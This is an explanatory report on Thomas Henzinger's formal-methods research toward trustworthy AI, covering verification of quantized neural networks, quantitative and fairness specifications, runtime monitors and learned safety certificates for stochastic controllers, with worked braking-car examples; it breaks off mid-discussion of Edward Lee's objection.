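# Thomas Henzinger on trustworthy AI through formal methods

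## Who Henzinger is and why learned software is hard to verify

Formal methods use mathematics to prove facts about software, whereas ordinary testing only tries the software on examples. The computer scientist Thomas Henzinger has worked in this field since the early 1990s. He took his PhD at Stanford in 1991, taught at Cornell, Berkeley and EPFL in Lausanne, and was the founding president of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) from 2009 to 2022. He is still a professor there. In recent years he and his co-authors have also worked on neural networks, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

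Much of his earlier work concerned model checking. A model checker takes a mathematical model of a system and a requirement, checks every state the model can reach, and either confirms that the requirement always holds or returns a run that violates it. Henzinger's tool HyTech was the first model checker for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, according to *Thomas A. Henzinger*, a speaker biography from the European software conference ETAPS. Such systems arise wherever a computer controls something physical, such as an aircraft or an engine, because the program runs in separate steps while the machine moves continuously.

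Thomas Henzinger's group at ISTA lists "Trustworthy AI" among its current projects, and in its VAMOS project it names neural networks as software that is difficult to verify. The group's 2026 publications include *Certificates in AI: Learn but verify*, a magazine article Henzinger wrote with Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia for *Communications of the ACM*.

Henzinger also chairs Austria's national research council, FORWIT, and sits on the Scientific Council of the European Research Council, according to a 2024 ISTA biography. At FORWIT he heads a working group on AI that runs from September 2025 to the end of 2026. The group aims to foster dialogue across sectors "to promote AI", according to FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria*. This is the council's position and doesn't show what Henzinger himself thinks about AI's dangers. AI did not come up when Könighofer interviewed him about his research in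 *From Static to Runtime Verification* (2023). The sources consulted contain no statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI law.

### A car that has to stop

A car driving towards a stationary obstacle illustrates the vocabulary. The *state* is everything needed to predict what happens next, here the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second. The *controller* is the program that reads the state and selects the next action, either braking or holding the speed. The *specification* is an exact statement of what must never happen, in this case d reaching zero.

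Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. From speed v, the car then needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. The margin is d − v²/16. The controller reads the state ten times a second. It brakes fully once the margin is 5 metres or less and otherwise holds the speed, which never exceeds 20 m/s.

The car always stops in time if it starts with more than 5 metres of margin. After t seconds of full braking, it has covered vt − 4t² metres and its stopping distance has shrunk by the same amount, so the margin stays constant while the car brakes. The margin shrinks before braking, but the car covers at most 2 metres between two readings. It therefore still has more than 3 metres of margin when it begins to brake, and it stops more than 3 metres short of the obstacle.

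That argument is a *proof of correctness*. It covers infinitely many runs, and an engineer can complete it before anyone drives the car, which is what *static verification* means. But the proof is about a model of the car, and it no longer applies on ice, where the brakes deliver less than the assumed 8 metres per second squared. A *monitor* is a second program that reads d and v during the drive and raises an alarm if the margin falls below 3 metres, which the proof had ruled out. It covers only the run in progress, but it checks the actual drive rather than a model of it.

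A *neural network* can replace the hand-written rule. Each unit, or neuron, in its first layer multiplies d and v by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. Many neurons form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer yields a score, and the car brakes if the score is positive. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs fit the examples or earn enough reward.

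### What the learned version lacks

The physics and the specification are the same as before, but the margin is gone. The hand-written controller's code contains the quantity that the proof relies on, because the programmer was thinking about stopping distances. The network may contain nothing that corresponds to it, or something spread over hundreds of weights. In their 2020 paper *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner call neural networks "black-boxes", which makes it hard to explain how each input contributes to a decision. They wrote this about fairness, but the problem is general. Opacity here is a problem more for people than for machines, because every weight is available and a solver can process them all. But the weights don't provide a reason short enough to build a proof around.

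Neural networks are also hard to verify because they are nonlinear. In the abstract of a talk, *From Formal Methods for Continuous Systems to the Safety of Neural Network*, Henzinger (2023) describes the neural network as "a particular data structure for representing continuous nonlinear functions". His field had spent 35 years on functions over continuous states, and he sees networks as a good way to represent the certificates, or checkable witnesses of correctness, that the field's proofs need. But nonlinearity makes it hard to verify a given network. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). Fixing that choice for every unit makes the network a linear function, which standard methods handle quickly, but 96 units allow up to 2⁹⁶ combinations, about 8 followed by 28 zeros.

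Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, use this picture to recall why the basic verification question is NP-complete. If a computer is given the right combination, it can quickly check that some permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Finding that combination is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This result describes the worst case, and good tools discard most combinations without checking them individually.

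The lack of a complete specification is a different kind of difficulty, because a faster solver would not remove it. "Do not hit the obstacle" is complete enough for a car that receives d as a number. A car that has to work out d from a camera image also needs a specification of which images contain an obstacle, and nobody can write that down. This problem appears more in the set-up of Henzinger's papers than in their arguments. In the image experiments, the network must give an image x the label yᵢ if x differs by at most ε in every pixel from an example xᵢ that a person has labelled yᵢ. This requirement covers only a small box around each example.

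The explicit argument comes from Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry rather than Henzinger, although Seshia later became his co-author. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, their paper, lists challenges that include formal specification and modelling the environment, such as the other drivers on the road.

### When the verified network is not the one in the car

The group's early papers on neural networks dealt with a narrower problem. To save energy and time, engineers often store a trained network's weights as small whole numbers, a step known as quantization, so the network that runs in a device differs slightly from the one that was trained. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which runs 8-bit networks. Most verification tools of the time checked an ideal network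 that calculates with exact real numbers.

Rounding a network's weights can change its decision. For example, a car might brake when the score 0.26x − 1.02 is positive. At x = 4, the score is 1.04 − 1.02 = +0.02, so the car brakes. Rounding the weight to 0.25 changes the score to 1.00 − 1.02 = −0.02, so the car drives on. A proof that the exact network brakes at x = 4 would be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the rounded network that the car runs.

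Giacobbe and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons, 96 of them in hidden layers, and produced rounded versions with 6 to 10 bits. For 300 test images, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most one or two grey levels could make the network misread the digit. They translated each question into a formula over individual bits that has a solution exactly when such an attack exists. They then ran an off-the-shelf solver on the formula with a limit of 16 hours. The median time was 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10. They compared the results with those of Reluplex, which verifies the exact network, on the 244 images for which every method finished.

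At 6 bits, the verdict on the exact network was wrong for the rounded one on 28.3% of the images. Most of these errors are less worrying because they involve digits that the 6-bit network misread even without an attack, and a plain accuracy test would have exposed them. That network read only 73.4% of the digits correctly. The 8-bit result is more informative because accuracy was still 92.2%, yet the verdict was wrong for eight images (3.3%). In seven of them, the exact network was safe and the rounded one was open to attack. At 10 bits, two verdicts were wrong, one in each direction.

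Extra precision does not guarantee robustness either. The same paper contains a toy network that withstands attack with one bit after the binary point and with three, but not with two. Precision also matters beyond attacks on images. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores out of 100, the paper reports the largest possible gap between the predictions for two students who are identical except for gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average test error hardly changed. Unlike the digit experiment, this one needed no labels, because the requirement that gender must not matter can be stated exactly without knowing any student's correct score.

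Henzinger and colleagues then made the method faster, mainly by calculating, before the solver starts, an interval that must contain each neuron's input. If the whole interval lies below zero, the neuron's output is zero and the solver can skip the other cases. On a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters (weights and constants) and changes of up to four grey levels, the share of questions answered rose from 1.0% to 55.7%. Without the neuron simplification, the number of questions solved across all attack sizes fell from 318 to 88.

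The paper also proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits, though readers have often overestimated what this theorem shows. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. The proof builds neurons whose outputs are 2ᵏ bits wide, so that a single output can hold an entire truth table. The width is written in binary, so specifying it takes only about k symbols.

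Alsmann and colleagues find "some widespread misunderstanding" of this result. If the network is already rounded when it is given as input, verification is NP-complete, just as it is for exact networks, even when the specification can refer to bits. It is also NP-complete if the precision is a separate input but the specification consists of linear inequalities. The PSPACE result requires both a separate precision input and a specification that can refer to bits. The 2020 paper was therefore wrong to conclude that the extra hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks", and Alsmann and colleagues overstate their correction when they attribute it entirely to the specification language. No device runs neurons with 2ᵏ-bit outputs, and the theorem explains little about why 8-bit networks kept a solver running for hours.

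### What network verifiers can handle now

The tools have improved a great deal since these experiments. The best measure of their progress is an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are too loose. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

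The networks range from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, is more than 2,000 times the size of the network in the 2020 speed-up study, but the list shows only which problems the organisers set, not whether any tool solved them. Parameter counts are also misleading, since one network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, while the sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

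Rounding also remains a problem. Many tools assume exact real arithmetic, so for 2026 the organisers tightened the rules on counterexamples that work only within a numerical tolerance. Such a counterexample still earns full points, but it can no longer overturn another tool's proof. The organisers concede that a case very close to the boundary may fall on either side, depending on the details of how a computer runs the network.

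Repeated use may be a bigger obstacle than size to verifying the robots and autopilots that Henzinger had in mind in 2023. Networks that steer things can be small. The competition's collision-avoidance networks have 13,000 parameters and five inputs, which is well within the range of current tools. But most competition tasks concern a single pass through the network, while a car's safety depends on thousands of passes in a row, each of which changes the distance and speed that the network receives next. Some of the 2026 benchmarks approach that problem indirectly, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that serve as certificates for a control system.

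## Specifications that measure degree and probability

The braking car's specification gives a drive one of two verdicts, depending on whether d reaches zero. A car that touches the obstacle at walking pace therefore gets the same verdict as one that hits it at 20 m/s. Henzinger has argued since 2010 that two verdicts are too coarse and that a specification should often return a number. Learned systems were not the original reason for this argument. They hardly appear in the early texts, and the case for numbers looks somewhat different once they do.

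### From correct programs to better ones

In *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness*, a 2010 invited talk at the programming-languages conference POPL, Henzinger used the example of a system that must grant every request. An engineer choosing among systems that meet this requirement may prefer one that grants requests quickly or issues few unnecessary grants. If a system violates the requirement, ignoring one request in a thousand is less objectionable than ignoring half of them. A yes-or-no verdict discards both differences, and adding numbers to the model doesn't restore them. Verification tools already handled clocks and probabilities, but they still checked whether the system satisfied a formula.

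Henzinger's *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification* (2013) set out a research project on the same idea and added a more practical reason for it: "Real-world requirements are rarely complete and real-world programs are rarely correct." Engineers usually choose among several imperfect systems, and their requirements may conflict. If no system can meet all the requirements, a yes-or-no method can only report this, while a quantitative method can look for the system that comes closest.

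To define "closest", Henzinger proposed a distance d(S, r) between a system S and a requirement r. The old verdict is the special case in which the distance is 0 for a correct system and 1 for an incorrect one. One proposed distance is the long-run share of steps at which the system does something the requirement forbids. If r allows only punctual responses and every fourth response of S is late, this distance is 1/4. Distances should also obey the triangle inequality, d(S, r) ≤ d(S, S′) + d(S′, r). If the code is within 1 unit of a simplified model S′, and the model is within 2 units of the requirement, then the code is within 3 units of the requirement. Engineers could therefore keep analysing the simple model and transfer the result to the code, as they do in ordinary verification.

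Henzinger made much the same case in a 2015 talk at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, *From Boolean to Quantitative Methods in Formal Verification*. By 2021 the emphasis had moved from choosing among designs to coping with systems that nobody can fully verify. In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) write that systems are growing in complexity faster than verification is improving, partly because of neural networks, and they respond by checking one run at a time.

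Henzinger presented this framework in an invited talk the same year and listed four advantages of monitors whose verdict is a number:

- The verdict can be approximate, so it need not equal the exact value of the property.
- The monitor can make its best effort on every possible behaviour, whereas a yes-or-no monitor may never reach a verdict.
- The same framework covers yes-or-no properties and quantitative ones, such as average response time.
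- The monitor can use counters, which have no upper limit, and is not confined to a fixed number of states.

Even for a simple measure such as the longest response time, an exact monitor needs two counters, one for the current wait and one for the longest wait so far.

### A property as a function

A run is an infinite sequence of events, such as requests and acknowledgements. A yes-or-no property is a set of runs, or equivalently a function that assigns 1 to the runs in the set and 0 to all others. Henzinger and Saraç generalise this by allowing more values. A *quantitative property* is a function p: Σ^ω → D, where Σ is the set of possible events, Σ^ω is the set of all runs and D is an ordered set of values, usually numbers.

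Short runs are enough to see the effect. Suppose a server must always respond within 10 seconds, and three runs contain four requests each.

| Response times (seconds) | Always within 10? | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 11 | no | 5 | 11 |
| 2, 3, 4, 60 | no | 17.25 | 60 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | yes | 10 | 10 |

Both measures separate the two failing runs, as Henzinger wanted. But the average also ranks the first run, which fails, above the third, which passes. That ranking is sensible for a web shop but dangerous for a brake command with a hard deadline. A third measure, the share of late responses, is 1/4 for both failing runs, so it does not separate them. Replacing a yes-or-no requirement with a number therefore means choosing a measure, and a bad choice can hide the failure that the original requirement was meant to catch.

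The choice of measure matters more for infinite runs. If vᵢ is the value at step i, the *limit average* is the limit of (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n as n grows. It suits long-run quantities such as power consumption or mean time between failures, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. A server that takes 60 seconds once and 2 seconds every time after that has a limit average of 2. A *discounted sum*, Σ λⁱvᵢ with λ between 0 and 1, gives the early steps most of the weight. With λ = 1/2, the times 2, 3, 4, 11 yield 5.875, while 11, 2, 3, 4 yield 13.25. Henzinger's group is still working on such measures, and ISTA's *Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software* lists a 2026 paper on monitoring discounted sums.

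Each of these numbers describes a single run. To score a whole system, an engineer must take either the worst or the average value across its possible runs.

### Degree, probability and fairness

Numbers enter specifications in at least three ways, and the differences matter for learned systems.

A *degree of violation* belongs to one run. For the server, with response times xᵢ, it could be

V(run) = max(0, maxᵢ xᵢ − 10),

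which is 1 second for the first run in the table, 50 for the second and 0 for the third. In the interview with Könighofer, Henzinger named "the degree of failure" as something a monitor may watch.

A *probability of satisfaction* belongs to the system. If φ is a yes-or-no property, it is

P(φ) = P({runs that satisfy φ}).

Each run still either passes or fails, and the number is the probability that a run passes. If each response independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being late, the probability that 1,000 responses in a row are on time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

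A *statistic over many decisions* is different again, and group fairness is the standard example. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, consider a bank that lends to applicants from two groups, A and B. One measure, demographic parity, is the gap in acceptance rates:

Δ = P(accepted | A) − P(accepted | B).

A Δ of 0 counts as fair. No single decision satisfies or violates this requirement, because rejecting one applicant from group B does not show whether there is a gap or how large it is. Δ is the difference between two probabilities, so unlike the probability of an event, it can be negative.

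Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the bank accepts 60 from A and 45 from B, for an observed gap of 0.15. Another measure, disparate impact, divides one rate by the other and gives 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, where 1 would be fair. A third, equal opportunity, compares only the applicants who would repay. If 80 people in A and 60 in B would repay, and the bank accepts 56 and 42 of them, both rates are 70% and the gap is zero. The same decisions are therefore unfair by the first two measures but fair by the third. Henzinger and colleagues leave open which measure is right. Mathematics can't settle that question, but whoever writes a mathematical specification has to choose one. Equal opportunity is also harder to measure, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

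A specification can also distinguish what happened from what was likely to happen. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reduce the problem to coin tosses. Coin i lands heads with probability pᵢ, and the outcome xᵢ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After t tosses, "outcome fairness" is the average of the xᵢ and "bias fairness" is the average of the pᵢ, with 1/2 as the fair value of both. A fair coin that lands heads four times in a row scores 1 on outcomes and 1/2 on bias. "Current fairness" is the latest probability alone. If the coins have probability 0.2 for 100 tosses and 0.5 for the next 100, bias fairness is 0.35 while current fairness is 0.5. A regulator investigating past discrimination would want the average, while a customer applying today would care more about the current value. A monitor can observe the outcomes, but it has to estimate the probabilities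 from them, with a margin of error.

### Why "always" fails for random and learned systems

Suppose random gusts push the braking car forward, and the strength of each gust follows a bell curve. A bell curve has no upper limit, so every controller, excellent or terrible, fails under some sequence of gusts. Asking whether every possible run stays safe therefore can't distinguish a good controller from a bad one. The probability of a safe drive can, and a proof can sometimes put a lower bound on it. An engineer could instead assume that no gust exceeds some maximum, which makes a yes-or-no proof possible again, but only for drives on which the assumption holds.

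Learned systems have this problem even without wind. The 8-bit digit classifier misread some digits when it was not under attack, so it does not meet the requirement "always reads the digit correctly". A useful requirement would instead limit its error rate, which depends on the population of inputs. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing stresses that a specification must say which distributions of data it covers, because a learned model is meant for the kinds of data that the real world produces. A hiring tool that is fair to one population of applicants may be unfair to another.

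This is in tension with what Henzinger wrote in 2013. He regarded probability as only one important kind of quantity and planned to concentrate on the worst case, because it is hard to justify assumptions about how likely each input to a program is. Machine learning makes such assumptions harder to avoid, but they are still no easier to justify.

### Does trust require numbers?

These ideas suggest an argument about trustworthy AI:

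1. Trust in a system requires a stated requirement that somebody can check.
2. For learned systems, the requirement is often a matter of degree.
3. Therefore specifications for learned systems must be quantitative.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, since Henzinger does not set it out in this form in the texts discussed here. Its first premise is implicit in *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026), which describes AI systems that deliver verifiable certificates along with their results, so that people can trust the results. Such a certificate has to certify that a result meets some requirement. The premise is too strong as a claim about all trust, since people trust taxi drivers on their record without any formal requirement. It is more plausible as a claim about trust that rests on proofs or monitors.

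Henzinger states the second premise only about software in general. His fairness papers apply it to automated decisions about people, and its extension to all learned systems is this report's reconstruction. Wing comes closer to stating that extension when she observes that fairness, robustness and privacy all involve continuous quantities or probabilities.

Henzinger draws the same conclusion about software in general in the 2010 talk, which advocates replacing yes-or-no specifications with quantitative measures. But the conclusion doesn't quite follow here. The second premise is qualified by "often," so the conclusion must be too, and a threshold turns any number back into a yes-or-no requirement. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines demographic parity this way, as a gap no larger than a chosen ε. Someone must eventually make a yes-or-no decision about whether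 the bank may keep using its software. The number is most useful before then, when the bank is comparing two models or watching a gap widen from 2 points to 4 under a limit of 5.

### When nobody can write the specification

A more basic objection is that learned systems have no specification that could be made quantitative. Leucker (2022) argued in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks?* that machine learning is popular precisely because no formal specification exists, which makes traditional verification inappropriate. Someone who could define exactly which images contain an obstacle would have much less need to train a network to find them. The computer scientist Daniel Neider makes a similar point in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Daniel Neider* (2025), saying that developers start from data and hope the model will do something good, without defining what "good" means. *Learning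 Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

Replacing yes-or-no specifications with numerical ones does not answer Leucker's objection, because a function from runs to real numbers is still a formal specification that somebody has to write.

The better reply is that a partial requirement can be worth checking. Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either, as Henzinger noted in 2013, and *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) describes the shortage as a major bottleneck for formal methods. Engineers can state "the car must not hit anything" as a requirement on the whole car, in terms of distance, even though nobody can define an obstacle in pixels. The formula for the lending gap does not depend on a theory of who deserves a loan. Leucker accepts part of this but adds, in a paper with the same title as the talk,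 that developers must formalise their informal requirements if they want formal evidence that they have built the right system.

The strength of this reply depends on what the partial requirement leaves out. A bank that rejects every applicant meets a requirement to have no lending gap, and a parked car meets a requirement never to hit a stationary obstacle. Engineers can close such loopholes by adding requirements, such as a minimum acceptance rate, but they may not anticipate them all. Researchers may also be tempted to verify whatever is easy to write down. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research on verifying learned models has concentrated on a narrow set of properties, especially local robustness, which the digit experiments tested.

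The reply fails for a requirement such as "give a helpful answer". Parts of it are easy to specify: the answer is in the language of the question, it contains nobody's home address, and any code in it compiles. But an answer can meet all of these and still be useless. For some missing specifications, Neider's team uses other neural networks as part of the specification and checks, for instance, whether a new network performs similarly to one known to perform well. For helpfulness, that would mean trusting a second network to recognise a helpful answer, and nobody has a specification for that network either. Average user ratings would supply a quantitative property that a monitor could track with a margin of error. But they measure whether people liked the answer, and a patient may give the highest rating to a clear, friendly explanation of the wrong dose.

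## Learning a controller together with a proof of its safety

Engineers can define precisely what it means to stop short of an obstacle, but nobody can yet define a helpful answer that way. When a requirement can be defined precisely, Henzinger and his co-authors propose that a learning system produce both a controller and evidence that the controller meets the requirement, in a form that a separate program can check. Nobody then has to trust the network or understand its weights. Barrett and colleagues call this approach "certifiable machine learning".

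Henzinger advocates using neural networks for both the controller and the certificate that serves as evidence of its safety. He defines a certificate as "a succinct witness for a desired property of a dynamical system" in the abstract of his keynote "Neural Certificates", listed on the *Keynote Speakers* page (2024) of the formal-methods conference ISoLA.

A certificate helps because its conditions concern only one step, while a car's safety depends on thousands of steps in a row. If no single step from a permitted state breaks these conditions, no sequence of steps does either. In a 2023 talk at the theory conference ICALP, Henzinger claimed only that learning the controller and the certificate together can reduce the complexity of the verification that remains. That verification is the part that takes the most computation.

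### What a certificate looks like

An *invariant* is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no step can leave. The proof that the braking car always stops in time uses the set of states with more than 3 metres of margin as its invariant. A *barrier function* describes an invariant by assigning a number to each state. For the car, B = 3 − margin is negative at every start and positive at every crash, and no step takes it from negative to positive. The learned controller had lost this margin, but a second network can supply another barrier function.

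Invariants and barrier functions show that nothing bad happens, while other certificates show that the system makes progress. A *ranking function* is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. The car's speed is a ranking function during braking. It falls by 0.8 m/s between readings, so a car travelling at 20 m/s stops within 25 readings. A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falls at every step, though the decreases may shrink. For example, if x halves at every step, x² is a Lyapunov function, and x approaches zero but never reaches it.

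Noise breaks these definitions, because an unlucky gust can push the function up. For random systems, the certificate is therefore a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Suppose the next x is 0.5x + w, where w is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and take V = x². The average of w is zero and the average of w² is 1/300, so

E[V(next x)] = 0.25x² + 1/300.

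On average, V falls by 0.75x² − 1/300 per step. At |x| = 0.1 the fall is 1/240, and it increases as |x| grows. V can still rise in a single step. From x = 0.1, for example, a gust of 0.1 raises it from 0.01 to 0.0225. Once |x| is below 1/15, V rises on average, because the noise outweighs the pull towards zero. We can therefore use V to prove that x gets close to zero, but not that it settles there.

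*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) used certificates of this kind to prove that a system reaches a target region with probability 1 and stays there. The region must be one the system cannot leave. The region |x| ≤ 0.2 qualifies, since half of 0.2 plus the largest gust is 0.2 again. The expected number of steps to reach the region is at most the starting value of V divided by the smallest average decrease in V outside the region. From x = 1, this bound is 1/0.0267, or 37.5 steps, whereas without noise x would reach the region in three.

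### From a falling average to a 5% risk

A supermartingale can also bound the probability of an accident. Suppose V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 20 everywhere in the unsafe region. Let q be the probability that V ever reaches 20. If we stop the process when V first reaches 20, its expected value is at least 20q, because V is at least 20 in the runs that reach it and at least zero in the others. But the expected value of a supermartingale cannot rise above its starting value, so 20q ≤ 1, and the probability of ever entering the unsafe region is at most 5%, however long the system runs. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one euro and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 euros.

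Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, turned this into a certificate for reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region. To prove a success probability of at least p, V must meet four conditions:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
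- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

The last condition also rules out the system running forever without reaching either the target or the unsafe region. The method cannot prove p = 1 when there is an unsafe region, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

These guarantees can be very pessimistic. In the noisy example, suppose x starts within 0.2 of zero, the target is |x| < 0.1, and |x| ≥ 0.9 is unsafe. Then V = 25x² meets all four conditions for p = 95%. But x can never leave |x| ≤ 0.2, so the true risk is zero.

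### How the loop works

Finding V by hand is easy for one variable and a simple equation. For a neural controller, it usually isn't. In a talk at ETAPS in 2023, Henzinger presented a procedure, based on these two papers, in which a *learner* proposes a certificate and a *verifier* tries to refute it. In the version by Žikelić and colleagues, it runs as follows:

1. The learner trains the controller alone by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe region.
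2. It then trains the controller and the certificate together. The training penalises each sampled state at which the certificate breaks a condition, and it estimates expected values by averaging over random next states.
3. The verifier lays a grid over the state space. At each relevant grid point, it checks that V falls on average by more than a safety margin, which covers the points in between.
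4. It also checks that V is low enough in every grid cell that contains a starting state and high enough in every cell that contains an unsafe one.
5. If every check succeeds, the procedure returns the controller with its guarantee. Otherwise the verifier adds the failing states to the training set, the grid becomes finer and the learner trains again. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

The margin in step 3 depends on how steeply the functions can change. In the noisy example with x between −1 and 1, moving x by a distance τ changes V(x) by at most 2τ and the expected next value by at most τ, so a margin of 3τ is enough. If every state lies within 0.001 of a grid point, the margin is 0.003. The smallest average fall outside the target |x| < 0.1 is about 0.0042, so the check succeeds. With a grid twice as coarse, the margin is 0.006, and the check fails near |x| = 0.1 even though the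 certificate is correct. Steeper functions need a larger margin, so the training also penalises steep networks.

Step 3 needs the expected value of a neural network under random noise, for which there is generally no usable formula. The verifier divides the noise into small ranges and uses interval arithmetic to compute limits on the network's output over each range. At x = 0.5, the next state is 0.25 + w, and four equal noise ranges give next states of at most 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The average of their squares is 0.079, an upper bound on the true expected value of 0.066. The verifier can't rely on averaging over random samples, which gives only statistical confidence, but this is good enough for the learner because its mistakes only make the process take longer.

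### What the early experiments proved

Lechner and colleagues tested the loop on two systems with two state variables each. One was a linear system with limits on the control action. The other was an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to keep upright by applying torque, with noise added to its angle and speed. The controllers were networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and they stayed fixed while the learner trained only the certificate. The loop proved stability with probability 1 for the linear system after four rounds and 559 seconds, and for the pendulum after two rounds and 176 seconds.

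Žikelić and colleagues also trained the controller and added an unsafe region. The table shows the highest probability they could prove for each task, next to the result of a simpler method that looks for a stability certificate and then considers safety.

| Task (two state variables) | Stability first, then safety | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
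| Avoiding two obstacles | failed | 90.4% |

The comparison is good evidence for considering the two goals together. The probabilities are lower bounds, so the controller with 90.4% may crash in fewer than one run in ten. But nobody has ruled out a crash rate of about one in ten, which would be far too high for an aircraft.

A second experiment started from controllers with only a fifth of the initial training. When these controllers stayed fixed, the loop failed on all three tasks. When the learner could change them, the loop proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum after seven rounds. The loop can repair a mediocre controller, but it needs a decent one to start from. A failure is hard to interpret, because the controller may be unsafe, the certificate may be badly trained or the grid may be too coarse.

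*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) explains why high probabilities were difficult to prove. To prove 99.9999%, V must climb from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe region. A function this steep needs a large margin and therefore an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead trained the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. With this change and tighter estimates of steepness, they consistently verified requirements with probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The low figures of 2022 were therefore largely due to a weakness in the checking method.

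### Richer requirements and larger systems

Many requirements are more complicated than reaching one place and avoiding another. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charger forever. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) cover a broad class of such requirements in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*. They attach a small automaton to the system, a machine with finitely many states that tracks what the run has achieved. One part of the certificate bounds the probability that the run ever leaves a safe set. Another part shows that a run inside the set keeps returning to the automaton's accepting states. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), from about the same time, also presents its certificate as the first for this class.

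The theory by Henzinger and colleagues covers more than their experiments, which involve only random walks on a line. In the main example, each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, and the walk has to return to zero or below infinitely often. If it passes 100, it stays there and fails. The method proved a success probability of 99.99% in 27 seconds on a laptop. It used a constraint solver, not neural networks, to look for the coefficients of linear functions, and one function it could have found is (5/16)x − 9. Even the best solvers struggled, and the team suggests learning as a possible remedy. The certificates are also incomplete, so a system can meet its requirement without having one.

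The number of state variables limits these methods more than the size of the network does. The grid in the noisy example needs about 1,000 points for one variable. At the same spacing, two variables need a million and five need 10¹⁵. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) handles more variables by building the check into the training. The method divides the state space into cells, calculates how badly each condition could fail anywhere in a cell, and trains the networks to bring the total to zero. A total of zero is itself the proof that the conditions hold. To limit the number of cells, the method splits only the worst ones and merges others. It handles continuous-time random systems with up to five state variables, while the examples for a comparable 2025 method had two.

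For systems with ten or more variables, Kong and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee based on sampled states. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. But the safety proof needs them to hold there too, and a controller might steer the system through that part. A drone treated as a rigid body has 12 state variables: three for position, three for orientation and six for their rates of change. Full guarantees for random systems are therefore far from covering an ordinary drone, let alone a car that steers by camera. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes "an acute need for scalable solutions".

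### Edward Lee's objection

Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether certainty is the right goal at all. In "Certainty vs. Intelligence", a keynote from the same ISoLA programme as Henzinger's, Lee argues that complex environments seem to require AI, that AI resists certainty, and that certainty and intelligence "may be fundamentally incompatible". One of Lee's arguments uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

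P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

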